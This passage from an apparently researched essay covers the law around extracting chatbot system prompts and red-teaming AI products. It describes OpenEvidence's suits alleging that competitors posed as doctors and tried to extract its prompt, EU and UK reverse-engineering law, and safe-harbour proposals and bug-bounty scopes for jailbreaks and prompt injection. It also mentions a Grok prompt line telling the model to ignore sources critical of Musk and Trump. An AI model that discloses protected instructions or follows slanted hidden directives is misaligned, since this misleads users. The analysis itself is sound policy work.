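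Pathway relied on *hiQ* to argue that the CFAA does not cover a public website. But Mullie was using a registered account, and according to OpenEvidence, the public version allowed only two questions a week. Pathway had a better argument about loss, because OpenEvidence described no damage to its computers and the Supreme Court said in *Van Buren* that the statute's definitions focus on technological harms. OpenEvidence could reply that the definition of loss includes the cost of responding to an offence.

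In response to the contract claim, Pathway argued that visitors could use the site without clicking to accept any terms. This argument might protect an anonymous visitor, but OpenEvidence alleged that Mullie had agreed to the terms when he registered.

No judge ruled on these arguments in the Pathway case. Doximity, a network for doctors that OpenEvidence was already suing in another case, announced in August 2025 that it was buying Pathway. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reports that OpenEvidence withdrew the case in October without prejudice, so it could bring the claims again. It planned to pursue them in its case against Doximity.

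### The Veracity and Doximity cases

OpenEvidence sued two more competitors in June 2025. It accused one of them, Veracity Health, of asking more than 600 carefully chosen questions to build a model that imitated OpenEvidence's own. It sued Veracity for breach of contract, false advertising and unfair competition, but did not claim that the answers were trade secrets. Steptoe suggests this may be because users can see a product's answers but not its prompt. OpenEvidence and Veracity told the court on 31 October that they had settled, and Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025) notes that the terms were not immediately available.

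OpenEvidence's lawsuit against Doximity was closer to the Pathway case. It alleged that Doximity executives and staff had posed as doctors, misused NPIs and tried to extract the system prompt. *Health Tech Startup Alleges Doximity Used Prompt Injection to Steal AI* adds that the complaint accused Doximity of using stolen data to develop its own products faster.

In September 2025, Doximity asked the judge to dismiss the case, accusing OpenEvidence of trying to "use the courts to stifle fair competition", according to Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity, Inc. et al* (2025). The defendants argued that the prompt was not secret because anyone could ask the chatbot for it. They also pointed out that OpenEvidence had alleged only an attempt.

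OpenEvidence responded by filing a new complaint without the trade-secret and copyright claims. It may have doubted it could win them, or wanted to avoid describing its prompt in detail to a competitor's lawyers. It kept its claims under the CFAA and for breach of contract and unjust enrichment (profiting unfairly at someone else's expense). Steptoe reports that Doximity later admitted that it had "caused queries regarding a 'system prompt' to be submitted", which does not amount to admitting that it obtained the prompt or broke the law.

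Doximity also made its own claims, including defamation and false advertising. In January 2026 Judge Richard Stearns allowed both sides' claims to proceed, according to *醫療 AI 數據竊取疑雲落幕 OpenEvidence、Doximity 訴訟和解* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese report that draws on Fierce Healthcare's coverage. A judge at this stage generally assumes that the alleged facts are true and asks whether they would support a claim, so the ruling did not establish that Doximity had done anything unlawful. It did allow OpenEvidence to demand documents and testimony.

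OpenEvidence and Doximity reached an agreement in principle in mid-October 2026 and asked the court to dismiss all claims permanently. At the time, OpenEvidence faced a deadline to hand over important communications, after a dispute about the history in its messaging app. The legal fight included accusations of corporate espionage and doctor impersonation (Hughes, 2026, *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*).

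| Defendant | Main allegation | Claims | How the case ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathway | False credentials and attempts to obtain the system prompt | Trade secrets, CFAA, contract, Section 1201, unfair competition | Withdrawn in October 2025 after Doximity bought Pathway |
| Veracity | More than 600 questions used to imitate the model | Contract, false advertising, unfair competition | Settlement reported to the court in October 2025 |
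| Doximity | Impersonating doctors and attempts to obtain the system prompt | CFAA, contract and unjust enrichment among others, after OpenEvidence dropped trade secrets and copyright | Settled in October 2026 |

### Questions the lawsuits left open

Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* (2025) reported that lawyers and law professors found the trade-secret claim the most interesting part of OpenEvidence's first complaint. No court in these cases decided whether a system prompt can be a trade secret, or whether persuading a chatbot to reveal one is an improper means of acquiring it.

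The surviving CFAA claim does not resolve much either. OpenEvidence alleged both that Doximity's people had posed as doctors and that they had tried to extract the prompt. A final judgment might have addressed these allegations separately and clarified whether an honest account holder who asks for a prompt risks liability for hacking. The settlement also prevented a decision on what OpenEvidence could recover for breach of its terms if it had lost no trade secret.

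AI companies may still change their contracts because of these cases. Steptoe concludes that developers need strong terms of use, and recommends explicit bans on prompt injection, model extraction, reverse engineering and high-volume collection of outputs. These bans are sensible for a company worried about competitors, but they apply to every user, so a newspaper checking a chatbot for bias would also breach them.

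Perko suggests in *Defending the Algorithm™* that terms of use alone may not be enough to protect a trade secret, and recommends adding technical controls and keeping records of suspicious queries. Researchers can expect companies to keep such records. OpenEvidence sent Pathway a log of messages from Mullie's account before suing, and quoted individual messages in its complaint.

### How a public-interest researcher differs from a rival

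A researcher who uses a real name, has no competing product and stops when told to would be a much less attractive defendant than Pathway or Doximity. A company suing the researcher would have no false credentials to support a misrepresentation claim and no sales from which to calculate unjust enrichment, and would find it harder to show that it had lost customers to a competitor.

A researcher who publishes the full text of a valuable prompt permanently destroys its secrecy, whereas a rival that obtains it will probably keep it to itself. In that respect the researcher could do more damage. Federal trade-secret law has no general exception for publication in the public interest. Quoting only the relevant lines would reduce this risk, though it would make the finding harder for others to check.

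Some legitimate research also needs access that the company restricts. Suppose a journalist wants to know whether the doctors-only version of a medical chatbot favours one manufacturer's drugs. Borrowing a doctor's identity would be close to what OpenEvidence accused Mullie of doing. Working with a doctor who has a genuine account would avoid the false credentials, but the doctor might then breach the terms instead.

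Companies have sued public-interest researchers over similar work on social media. In 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had reported on hate speech on the platform, alleging that it had collected posts in breach of X's terms. Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case in March 2024, finding that X was trying to punish the group for its speech. X appealed. The ruling suggests that a company may struggle to recover losses caused by critical findings, even when it presents the claim as one about data collection.

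In September 2024, OpenAI sent warning emails to users who had tried to uncover the reasoning of its new o1 model, which ChatGPT showed only in summary. The emails told them to stop and said that they could lose access to the model if they committed further violations. One recipient, Marco Figueroa, who managed Mozilla's bug bounty programme for generative AI, complained that this hindered his safety research.

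## How European Union and British law treat the same work

EU copyright law gives researchers some rights to study software, and no contract can remove them. These rights date from 1991, when people bought programs on disks, and they belong to whoever has a copy. Suppose Ana, who lives in an EU country, opens a chatbot account and gets the chatbot to reveal its system prompt. Her colleague Jonas installs the same company's app on his phone and examines its files. Jonas has the stronger rights because he has a copy of the software he is studying, even though his work looks more like hacking.

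### Studying a copy of a program

Most of those rights come from *Directive 2009/24/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009), usually called the Software Directive.

| Right | Who has it | Can a contract remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| To run the program and correct its errors | A lawful acquirer, within the program's intended purpose | A contract can regulate error correction but not forbid it |
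| To make a necessary back-up copy | Anyone with a right to use the program | No |
| To observe, study or test the program to learn the ideas behind it | Anyone with a right to use a copy, during the loading, running or other use they are entitled to | No |
| To decompile the program so that other software can work with it | Anyone with a right to use a copy, if decompiling is indispensable | No |

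The right to observe and test covers much of what Jonas wants to do. He can run the app, record which messages it blocks and work out the rule, even if the terms of service forbid reverse engineering. He can also publish a description of what he finds without infringing copyright in the program. The EU's Court of Justice held in *SAS Institute v WPL* (2012), reproduced by IPPT, that copyright does not protect a program's functionality.

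Decompiling, which means turning a program's machine code back into readable code, is more restricted. The Software Directive allows it for making an independently created program work with other programs, and forbids using the results for anything else. This could help someone building an alternative app, but Jonas only wants to know what the filter blocks.

The Court of Justice ruled in *Top System* (2021) that a lawful purchaser may also decompile a program to correct errors that affect its operation, without meeting the conditions that apply to decompiling for interoperability. Selor, the Belgian government's recruitment office, wanted to switch off a faulty function in a program written by Top System and had decompiled part of it. The law firm Wiggin explains that a contract can set out how the purchaser corrects errors but cannot ban correction altogether. According to IPPT's *The lawful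 purchaser of a computer program may decompile that program*, the purchaser may decompile only as much as the correction requires and may not use the result for any other purpose.

*Top System* would help Jonas if the app crashed whenever someone typed a particular surname. It would probably not help if the company had designed the app to silently drop one political party's slogans, because the Court treated an error as a defect that makes a program malfunction. The US exemption for security research has a similar gap. Even when there is a real error, publishing decompiled code is risky because of the limit on using the result.

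### Encrypted files

If the app's files are encrypted, the law that applies depends on what they contain. The Software Directive does not prohibit an individual from bypassing the protection on a program, but it requires countries to act against people who distribute tools intended solely to bypass such protection, or who possess them for commercial purposes. For other works, such as text and films, the EU's 2001 Copyright Directive prohibits the bypassing itself if the person knows, or has reasonable grounds to know, what they are doing.

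In *Nintendo v PC Box* (2014), the Court of Justice applied the stricter rules to video games because they contain graphics and sound as well as code. An AI app contains text as well as code, so an AI company could make the same argument about a long system prompt stored in the app. Jonas could reply that the prompt controls the software and should be treated as part of the program, but the law on this is unsettled. A blocklist of single words is less of a problem, as in the United States.

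### Using an account without a copy

Ana has no copy of the chatbot, because the model, the filters and the system prompt stay on the company's servers. Her browser downloads the web page's code, which she may study. She could argue that her subscription gives her a right to use the program. But the right to observe and test belongs to someone with a right to use "a copy", so it probably doesn't override the terms she accepted.

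Ana does not infringe copyright in the company's programs by sending messages, because she copies none of their code, but she is still bound by the contract. In *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015), a price-comparison site had collected flight data from Ryanair's website in breach of its terms. EU law overrides some contractual limits on the use of databases, but the Court of Justice held that this applies only to databases the law protects. Ryanair could therefore restrict the use of its database by contract if the database had no such protection. A chatbot company could similarly argue that the Software Directive's limits on contracts do not apply where nobody receives a copy of the program.

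Publishing the prompt may infringe copyright in its text. EU law has no general fair use rule, only a list of specific exceptions. The quotation exception covers works that have already been lawfully made public, and a secret prompt may not meet that condition. An exception for reporting current events might help a journalist, but would be less useful to a hobbyist who posts the entire text months later.

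Criminal liability is less likely. A 2013 EU directive requires countries to criminalise intentional, unauthorised access to a computer system when the person breaches a security measure. Under its preamble, breaking terms of service should not alone be grounds for prosecution. The model's refusal to reveal its prompt is probably not a security measure, and it is also doubtful as an access barrier under US law. However, countries can adopt broader offences, so the researcher's liability may depend on where she lives.

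### Trade secrets and the public interest

The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 treats reverse engineering as a lawful way to learn a secret. It covers observing, studying, disassembling or testing a "product or object" that is available to the public. It also covers one that the researcher lawfully possesses, if they have no valid legal duty to limit what they learn from it.

This clearly covers Jonas's phone app if anyone can download it. The company might rely on its ban on reverse engineering, since the directive's preamble allows contracts to restrict the practice. But the condition about legal duties seems to apply only to products in someone's possession, not those available to the public. The Software Directive would also void a contractual ban on observing or testing a copy.

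Ana has to argue that a hosted chatbot is a "product or object". If a court disagreed, she could turn to a separate ground for lawful acquisition and argue that asking a public chatbot questions is consistent with honest commercial practices. The company would reply that she knowingly obtained text it had told the chatbot to withhold.

The directive's public-interest exception is an advantage over US law, which has no general equivalent. Courts must reject a trade-secret claim when someone acquired, used or disclosed the secret to exercise freedom of expression and information, including media freedom, or to reveal misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity in order to protect the general public interest. Disclosing the line that instructed Grok to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump would be a good candidate for the exception, if that line was a trade secret at all. A developer who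 publishes a small rival's entire prompt so that others can copy the product would have a poor case.

The exception does not cancel a contract or stop the company from closing an account. It is also a defence, so a researcher may have to pay lawyers for years before a court accepts it.

### The Newag trains

A dispute in Poland has shown how expensive legal fights over reverse engineering can be. 404 Media's *Polish Hackers Repaired Trains the Manufacturer Artificially Bricked* describes how three security researchers from a group called Dragon Sector helped a regional railway restart a train that had stopped working after independent maintenance. The researchers said they had found undocumented locks in the software of Impuls trains, made by the Polish company Newag. Rollingstock World's *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins* reports their claim that the code disabled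 trains that were in an independent workshop or had travelled a million kilometres. Newag has denied installing such locks.

Newag demanded that the repaired trains be taken out of service, then sued both the researchers and the repair company, SPS. A copyright case began in Warsaw on 28 August 2024, with Newag claiming almost six million złoty (about €1.4 million). Woźniak reports in *Newag admits* that Newag conceded the researchers had not modified the trains' software, which weakens any complaint that they interfered with it. But a company can still claim that copying or decompiling the software to study it infringed its copyright.

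Techdirt's *Train Maker Sues Hackers For Exposing Dodgy Efforts* reported that, two years after the repairs, Newag was pursuing claims in two courts. It sought $1.7 million in one, for copyright violations and unlawful competition, and $1.36 million in the other. Poland's competition authority and prosecutors had also taken up the matter, and SPS was preparing its own claim.

*Top System* should help the defendants, because a train that will not start has a fault that affects its operation. However, a manufacturer could argue that a lock that works as designed is not an error, and that publishing the findings goes beyond correcting one. These researchers had physical access to the trains and a customer who wanted them repaired. Ana has neither, but a company would find it harder to show that her messages to a chatbot had copied its code.

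### Access under the Digital Services Act

EU law also lets some researchers demand data from companies. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act applies to online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as very large. Researchers who study systemic risks, such as threats to elections or public health, can obtain internal data through a national regulator if it approves them, though a platform may object that disclosure would expose trade secrets. Those without this approval, including researchers at nonprofit organisations, can collect data that is already public on the platform.

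In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaching the Digital Services Act. The breaches included prohibiting eligible researchers, through its terms of service, from independently collecting public data, for example by scraping, and another concerned its "verified" blue checkmarks. X challenged the decision in court. The case matters for AI research because it shows that a regulator can punish a company for using its terms of service to obstruct research, at least when a statute gives researchers a right to the data.

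Article 40 may cover filters, because the Commission's rules on data requests give information about content-moderation systems as an example of what approved researchers can request. Researchers could also collect Grok's public replies on X and test them for bias. But Article 40 does not cover a stand-alone chatbot unless the Commission has designated it. The article also does not mention system prompts or authorise anyone to extract them.

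### Outside evaluators under the AI Act

Companies can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, which covers the most advanced models, signatories agree to give an adequate number of independent outside evaluators free access to these models, including versions with the fewest safety measures, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe.

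Signatories also promise not to retaliate legally or technically against these evaluators for testing a model or publishing their findings. Evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings as threats. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. The promise protects both evaluators' legal position and their accounts, so it resembles the two safe harbours that Longpre and colleagues proposed.

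However, the company chooses the evaluators under criteria it publishes, so a hobbyist who has only opened an account has no clear claim to protection. The chapter also concentrates on severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. A company's specification for its model should cover the system prompt, and an evaluator may test safeguards that include filters, but the Code gives the public no right to see the prompt or the filters and does not mention extraction. An evaluator who found political slant in a prompt might have trouble showing that the finding was part of the agreed work.

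### National protection for security research

A December 2025 decree changed Portugal's cybercrime law so that good-faith security researchers cannot be punished for certain acts of unauthorised access that serve the public interest in cybersecurity. They must be looking for vulnerabilities they did not create, do no more than necessary, seek no financial gain beyond normal professional pay, and report promptly to the system's owner and the authorities. The exemption does not cover methods such as phishing and password theft.

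Belgium has had a similar rule since 2023. Researchers there must report a vulnerability quickly and need the national cybersecurity centre's agreement before they publish it, which seriously limits anyone who wants to inform the public. Both laws are about security vulnerabilities, so they probably wouldn't protect someone looking for commercial bias in a system prompt.

Germany has no comparable statute, despite years of proposals. In August 2026 its informatics society published a white paper calling for legal changes and better treatment of volunteer researchers. *Reform des Computerstrafrechts* (Petersen, Dönnebrink et al., 2026) lists criminal, trade-secret and copyright provisions that can affect the same person. In a 2024 case, a German court fined an IT contractor €3,000 for using a password found in a company's software to log in to that company's database. Jonas should therefore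 be careful about any passwords in the app's files, because his rights over his copy do not extend to the company's servers.

### Britain's Computer Misuse Act

Britain kept most of the EU's software rules when it left, including the right to observe and test a copy even if a contract forbids it. Its trade-secret rules rely partly on the older law of confidence, which has its own public-interest defence. Britain and the EU differ more in their criminal law.

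Under section 1 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, a person commits an offence by making a computer do something in order to gain access to a program or data, if the access is unauthorised and they know it. The offence does not require breaking through a security measure. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, and the Act has no defence for research, journalism or the public interest.

Jonas would face little legal risk in Britain for examining his own phone, since he can authorise access to it. Ana's position would be less certain. In the *Allison* case (1999), an American Express employee had permission to view some customer accounts but looked at others. The House of Lords held that permission to view certain data does not extend to other data of the same kind. A prosecutor could argue that Ana had permission to use the chatbot but not to read its prompt, and that she knew this because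 the terms forbade it. She could answer that the company's own system sent her the text in reply to an ordinary message. Her argument seems stronger, but she would have no research defence if it failed.

The government has promised to change this for some people. In December 2025 Security Minister Dan Jarvis said it was considering a defence for researchers who find and share vulnerabilities (CyberUp Campaign, *Security Minister*, 2025). In the May 2026 King's Speech, which sets out its planned laws, the government included reform of the Act in a National Security Bill.

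The planned defence is very narrow, according to people briefed on it who spoke to The Record for *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*. It would cover only scanning of internet-connected systems, and researchers would have to stop as soon as they found a vulnerability, before confirming that it was real. They would also have to be British nationals accredited by the UK Cyber Security Council, an accreditation that only about 300 people hold. Jen Ellis, an independent adviser to the government, said that rules based on professional status would "criminalise the individual, not the act". The Home Office replied that it was still refining the proposal and had to balance research against national security.

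Reform of the Computer Misuse Act was still some way off in late 2026. In July the CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign mentioned as several peers call for CMA reform* described the National Security Bill as "forthcoming". Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that a separate Cyber Security and Resilience Bill reached a late stage in November, when the House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments. But the government had introduced that bill without any reform of the Act.

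The planned reforms would also create Cybercrime Risk Orders, which would let the authorities restrict what a suspect may do even before there is enough evidence to prosecute. The government expects to introduce them in late 2027 or early 2028, according to *Police Chiefs Cite TfL Hack in Push for Cybercrime Risk Orders* (Poireault, 2026). The police want the orders for dangerous offenders, such as the two men jailed for attacking London's transport authority. Without a broad research defence, though, it would be important to define carefully whom the orders can cover. The proposed defence would not help Ana even if she were one of the 300 accredited professionals, because asking a chatbot for its instructions is not scanning.

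## Existing and proposed safe harbours

In the United States, researchers who test AI products depend largely on promises from the companies. Several companies say they will not sue people who report security flaws in good faith. These promises often leave out research on bias or honesty, and a researcher who relies on one can still lose their account.

### The 2024 proposal

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), which the Copyright Office quoted when it considered AI research, is the best-known plan for broader protection. It reviews the policies of seven companies: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Inflection, Midjourney and Cohere. One of its 23 authors is Reid Southen, the artist whose three accounts Midjourney had banned.

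The companies' terms prohibited much of the work that finds flaws in models, such as bypassing safety measures. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification when they enforced their rules, and the review found an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. Most of the existing safe harbours covered traditional security problems, such as unauthorised access to accounts. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the right to decide alone whether a researcher had acted in good faith. The review found a full safe harbour only at Cohere.

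Midjourney's terms warned users that if they knowingly infringed copyright and this cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". Longpre and colleagues read this as an attempt to deter research. The warning is aimed at infringers, but someone testing whether an image generator copies film stills has to generate copies to prove that it does.

The evidence that such terms deter people is weaker than the evidence about the terms themselves. Longpre and colleagues report that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research, but they withhold most of the details to protect the researchers. They also rely on informal conversations among themselves and their colleagues, some of whom described choosing milder topics or sharing results only with close contacts. They acknowledge that this sample leaves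 out anyone who gave up before starting, so it may understate the problem. It could also overstate the problem, because researchers who have had trouble with a company are more likely to help write a paper about it.

The paper proposes two voluntary commitments. Under the legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue or threaten anyone who does good-faith research within its disclosure rules. The company also treats the research as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, brings no claim under Section 1201, and waives any terms of service that would forbid the work. If someone else sues the researcher, the company makes it known that the research was in good faith. Under the technical safe harbour, the company makes "all reasonable efforts" not to penalise the researcher's account.

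Researchers would have obligations too. They would have to test only the systems the company had put in scope, report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They could not disrupt the service or violate anyone's privacy. If a flaw exposed other people's data, they would have to stop testing, report it and delete their copies.

These conditions concern only the researcher's conduct, so a hobbyist could qualify as easily as a professor. Longpre and colleagues consider it essential that the company is not the only judge of whether a researcher acted in good faith. A researcher taken to court could show that they had met the published conditions. But a company can waive only its own claims, so protection from prosecution has to come from governments, through a statute or a policy like the Justice Department's.

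The proposed scope is broad and includes any model behaviour that the company's usage policy forbids. Getting a chatbot to recite its system prompt would seem to fit. However, the conditions forbid researchers from intentionally accessing confidential data belonging to others, and a company could argue that its system prompt is such data.

### Why a promise not to sue is not enough

A company that has given up its right to sue a researcher can still close the researcher's account. Researchers often use one account for several projects, so a ban over one study can end the others. Replacing the account can also be difficult. Midjourney, for example, blocked credit cards and email addresses, and the lost subscription fees came to hundreds of dollars. The Copyright Office cited this argument about accounts in 2024.

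Account closures matter more for chatbots than for many earlier products. Anyone can use a search engine without an account, and many social media posts are public, but most leading AI models require a login and show their answers only to the person who asked. The company therefore controls who can examine the product. Longpre and colleagues add that the threat of a ban may keep careful researchers from studying a flaw, while people who exploit that flaw may not care about losing an account.

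Companies have difficulty telling the two apart. Longpre and colleagues propose two solutions. In the first, a university, nonprofit or government programme approves researchers in advance, gives them access through its own API keys and takes responsibility for any misuse. They suggest starting with the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US programme that already distributes computing credits from AI companies. Meta has used a similar arrangement for its social media data, with the University of Michigan as the intermediary.

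In the second, the company still controls access but has to run a fair appeals process. It explains each suspension, ideally lets an independent body review it, and restores the account if the research was in good faith.

Advance approval suits a university team testing a model's answers, but it would be of little help to many researchers studying hidden instructions. The API often bypasses the parts of the product they want to examine. For example, the filter that stopped ChatGPT from writing "David Mayer" affected the apps but not the API. Hobbyists may also have no institution to vouch for them. Anyone with an account can appeal a ban, but only after it has interrupted their work.

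The proposal had some effect before it was published, as OpenAI read an early draft and then extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". This was a real concession, although Longpre and colleagues thought the limits were still ambiguous, and the word "academic" gives journalists little protection. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter that accompanied the paper, according to a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI.

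### Standard reports and shared coordination

Researchers with legal protection still need someone to report flaws to. *Position: In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) calls for standard flaw reports and for companies to run disclosure programmes with a broad scope and a legal safe harbour. It also proposes a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected, because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others. The paper's 34 authors include Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer.

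That last proposal is less useful for findings about system prompts, since a slanted line in Grok's prompt affects only Grok. It would help more when several products share a component. For instance, if someone found a political restriction in an open model's weights, every business that had built on those weights would need to know.

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. The systems' forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Only three systems accepted anonymous reports, and many researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. The team then built its own form, which has six required fields and can send one report to several companies and incident databases. Researchers can also download the report and choose where to send it.

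The developers who were consulted wanted each report to identify the model, its version, how the researcher accessed it and where the researcher was. Readers need much the same details to judge an extracted prompt, so a common reporting form could make hobbyists' findings easier to check and the flaws they report easier to fix.

The form provides no legal protection. It also cannot guarantee anonymity, because a company that keeps logs could search them for the messages quoted in a report and identify the account. Even an anonymous reporter would therefore want the company to promise not to close their account.

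### HackerOne's AI safe harbour

In January 2026, HackerOne announced the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard statement that customers running disclosure programmes on its platform can adopt by changing a setting (HackerOne, 2026). The statement puts part of the 2024 proposal into practice. HackerOne had previously asked the Justice Department to explain how the department's policy on good-faith security research applies to AI. Cohen told CyberScoop that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research" (*HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*).

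A company that adopts the statement recognises good-faith AI research as authorised and agrees not to take legal action over it. The company also grants limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service and supports the researcher if a third party makes a claim. According to HackerOne's guide, the statement covers work on model behaviour, unintended outputs, safety bypasses and robustness. It says the company and the researcher should try to agree on what counts as good faith and, if they cannot, look to accepted practice rather than leave the decision to the company. A company may not withdraw the protection retroactively.

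The statement applies only to AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls, so a business that builds a chatbot on someone else's model cannot authorise tests of that model. Adopting it does not expand the list of systems a programme covers. The commitments HackerOne describes do not include keeping a researcher's account open, though the exemption from terms of service might help, since a company would find it awkward to ban someone for breaking a rule it had waived.

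"Unintended outputs" may also be a poor description of the findings that matter most here. When a company deliberately writes a slanted instruction and the model follows it, the output is what the company intended. A researcher would have to argue that the work was a study of model behaviour in general.

It is hard to tell how many companies have adopted the statement. HackerOne's announcement names Anthropic, General Motors and Goldman Sachs among its customers but does not name any adopters. In May 2026, the AI safe harbour field in Anthropic's HackerOne record was blank. HackerOne turns on its older safe harbour, which covers conventional security research, by default for new programmes, but companies have to opt in to the AI version. That probably slows adoption, and a company has less reason to opt in if it has something to hide.

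### What company policies cover

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no channel for reporting flaws. Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI risks in their disclosure policies. Reports about stealing a copy of a model (90%) and prompt injection (71%) were usually in scope. Reports about jailbreaking (27%) and hallucination, in which a model states falsehoods as fact (17%), were in scope much less often.

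OpenAI has one of the broader programmes, a Safety Bug Bounty launched in March 2026 for problems that may not count as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). It covers harmful actions by AI agents, exposure of OpenAI's proprietary information, and ways of evading account bans. Jailbreaks are out of scope, although the company occasionally runs private programmes on particular dangers, such as biological risks. OpenAI may also reward other reports that show a direct path to user harm and a specific fix.

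Someone who recovered ChatGPT's system prompt might be able to report it as exposed proprietary information. OpenAI would then treat the exposure as the fault, whatever the prompt contained. If the prompt included an instruction to favour an advertiser, the researcher would want the public to know and OpenAI to remove the instruction, but the programme is designed to stop the leak. OpenAI makes no promise about lawsuits or accounts in the announcement. Its general disclosure policy welcomes good-faith hackers and refers them to its bug bounty page for the rules.

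OpenAI also selects outside testers for its own network. According to CyberScoop, the company commissions and assigns their work, and some members contribute as little as five to ten hours a year. The arrangement may produce useful findings, but it does not let outsiders choose what to examine.

Anthropic's bug bounty policy of May 2026 mainly covers flaws in the company's infrastructure and code. It puts jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations out of scope, but gives an email address for reporting them. Anthropic promises not to take legal action against people who research and disclose vulnerabilities under the policy. It is unclear whether that promise protects someone who emails a finding about the model, because such findings are out of scope. An earlier version, which Anthropic (2026) closed the same month, explicitly excluded red-teaming and adversarial testing of its models.

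Anthropic still reserves "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher acted in good faith, though it says it will generally presume so if researchers follow its guidelines. It also asks them not to publish anything about a vulnerability until they have its written confirmation, and sets no deadline for giving it. This is much weaker for researchers than the usual 90-day limit, or the 30 business days that normally limit delays under the EU's Code of Practice. Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing.

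The same policy partly addresses the problem of telling researchers from attackers. It requires researchers to register with a HackerOne email address and label their requests with their HackerOne name. Anthropic could use these identifiers to exempt researchers' accounts from automatic bans, but the policy does not promise that it will.

In its criteria for AI reports, Google (2023) accepted an extracted prompt only if it contained sensitive information. The test makes sense for a security programme, since a prompt is dangerous if it contains a password but not if it only covers tone. It would exclude most of the politically interesting findings, which contain nothing sensitive in that sense.

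Google created a separate AI bug bounty programme in October 2025. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reported that prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues were out of scope, although Google encouraged people to report them in other ways. But the FLARE-AI survey by Longpre and colleagues counts three of Google's four categories of prompt attack as in scope. An occasional researcher could easily misunderstand the scope if specialists and trade journalists describe it differently.

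GitHub, which Microsoft owns, makes a firmer legal promise than Anthropic does. It considers research that follows its policy authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the DMCA, and says it will not sue or contact the police over accidental or good-faith violations. It also grants a limited exemption from its site policies. The promise comes from GitHub's own bug bounty programme, so it does not show how Microsoft would treat research on its other AI products.

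| Company | Research covered | Is prompt extraction in scope? | Promise not to sue | Is the account protected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2026) | Security and listed safety risks; bias or honesty only case by case | Possibly, as exposed proprietary information | None in the safety programme's announcement; a 2024 promise covered security and academic model-safety research | No promise in the announcement |
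| Anthropic (May 2026) | Security; findings about model content go to a separate address | Not mentioned; probably excluded as model content | Yes, if Anthropic decides that the researcher acted in good faith | No promise |
| Google (2023 and 2025) | Security and some kinds of abuse; not jailbreaks or alignment | In 2023, only if the prompt held sensitive information | Not established | Not established |
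| Microsoft (GitHub only) | Security | Not established | Yes, naming the CFAA and DMCA | Limited exemption from site policies |
| Meta (2024) | Security | Not established | Yes, at Meta's discretion | Not established |
| xAI (2025) | Bypassing safeguards only for its own red team or with approval | Not established | Not established | Not established |

None of these policies clearly protects a researcher who extracts a system prompt to look for bias and then publishes it. OpenAI's policy comes closest to accepting the extraction, and GitHub's has the clearest legal wording, but neither explicitly permits the researcher to publish the prompt.

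### Why companies keep the scope narrow

Companies have practical reasons for separating security flaws from bad answers. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* explains that a security vulnerability is a loophole that needs a fix, whereas the risk of abuse often comes from the feature itself. An engineer can repair a faulty login page, but a company can only make a chatbot that writes persuasive letters less likely to write convincing lies, because removing that ability would mean removing the feature.

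A programme that paid for every rude or mistaken reply would also receive an enormous number of reports, many of which its staff could not reproduce. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks that only produce rude language or easily found information, and accepts reports of hijacked agents only if the attack works at least half the time. Anthropic similarly limited a 2025 test of its safety classifiers to invited researchers, saying it wanted to give them timely feedback.

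These are good reasons not to pay for such reports, but they don't justify leaving a company free to sue or ban the person who sends one. A safe harbour is separate from a bounty, so Google could decline to reward a report about political bias and still guarantee that it won't ban the researcher's account. This would require little beyond handling the occasional appeal.

The companies' better argument is that people would use the safe harbour as cover. Someone caught asking for help with a weapon could claim to be testing the model. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on the person's conduct, which a reviewer could examine afterwards. A real researcher would have reported the flaw, kept dangerous details confidential and stopped once they had shown the flaw existed. This reply works well for legal protection but is less convincing for protection against account suspension,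 because a company may need to block a dangerous user within minutes, before it knows whether they will report a flaw. Suspending the account quickly and then offering a fair appeal seems a reasonable compromise.

The narrow scope also leaves out the problems that the public encounters most. Piao and colleagues compared the policies with 320 reported incidents involving AI vendors. Most incidents concerned content safety, while the policies concentrated on technical vulnerabilities. The real difference may be smaller, because journalists probably report shocking answers more often than obscure bugs. But a programme that accepts only technical flaws would not have covered the line protecting Musk and Trump, which involved no break-in and exposed nobody's data.

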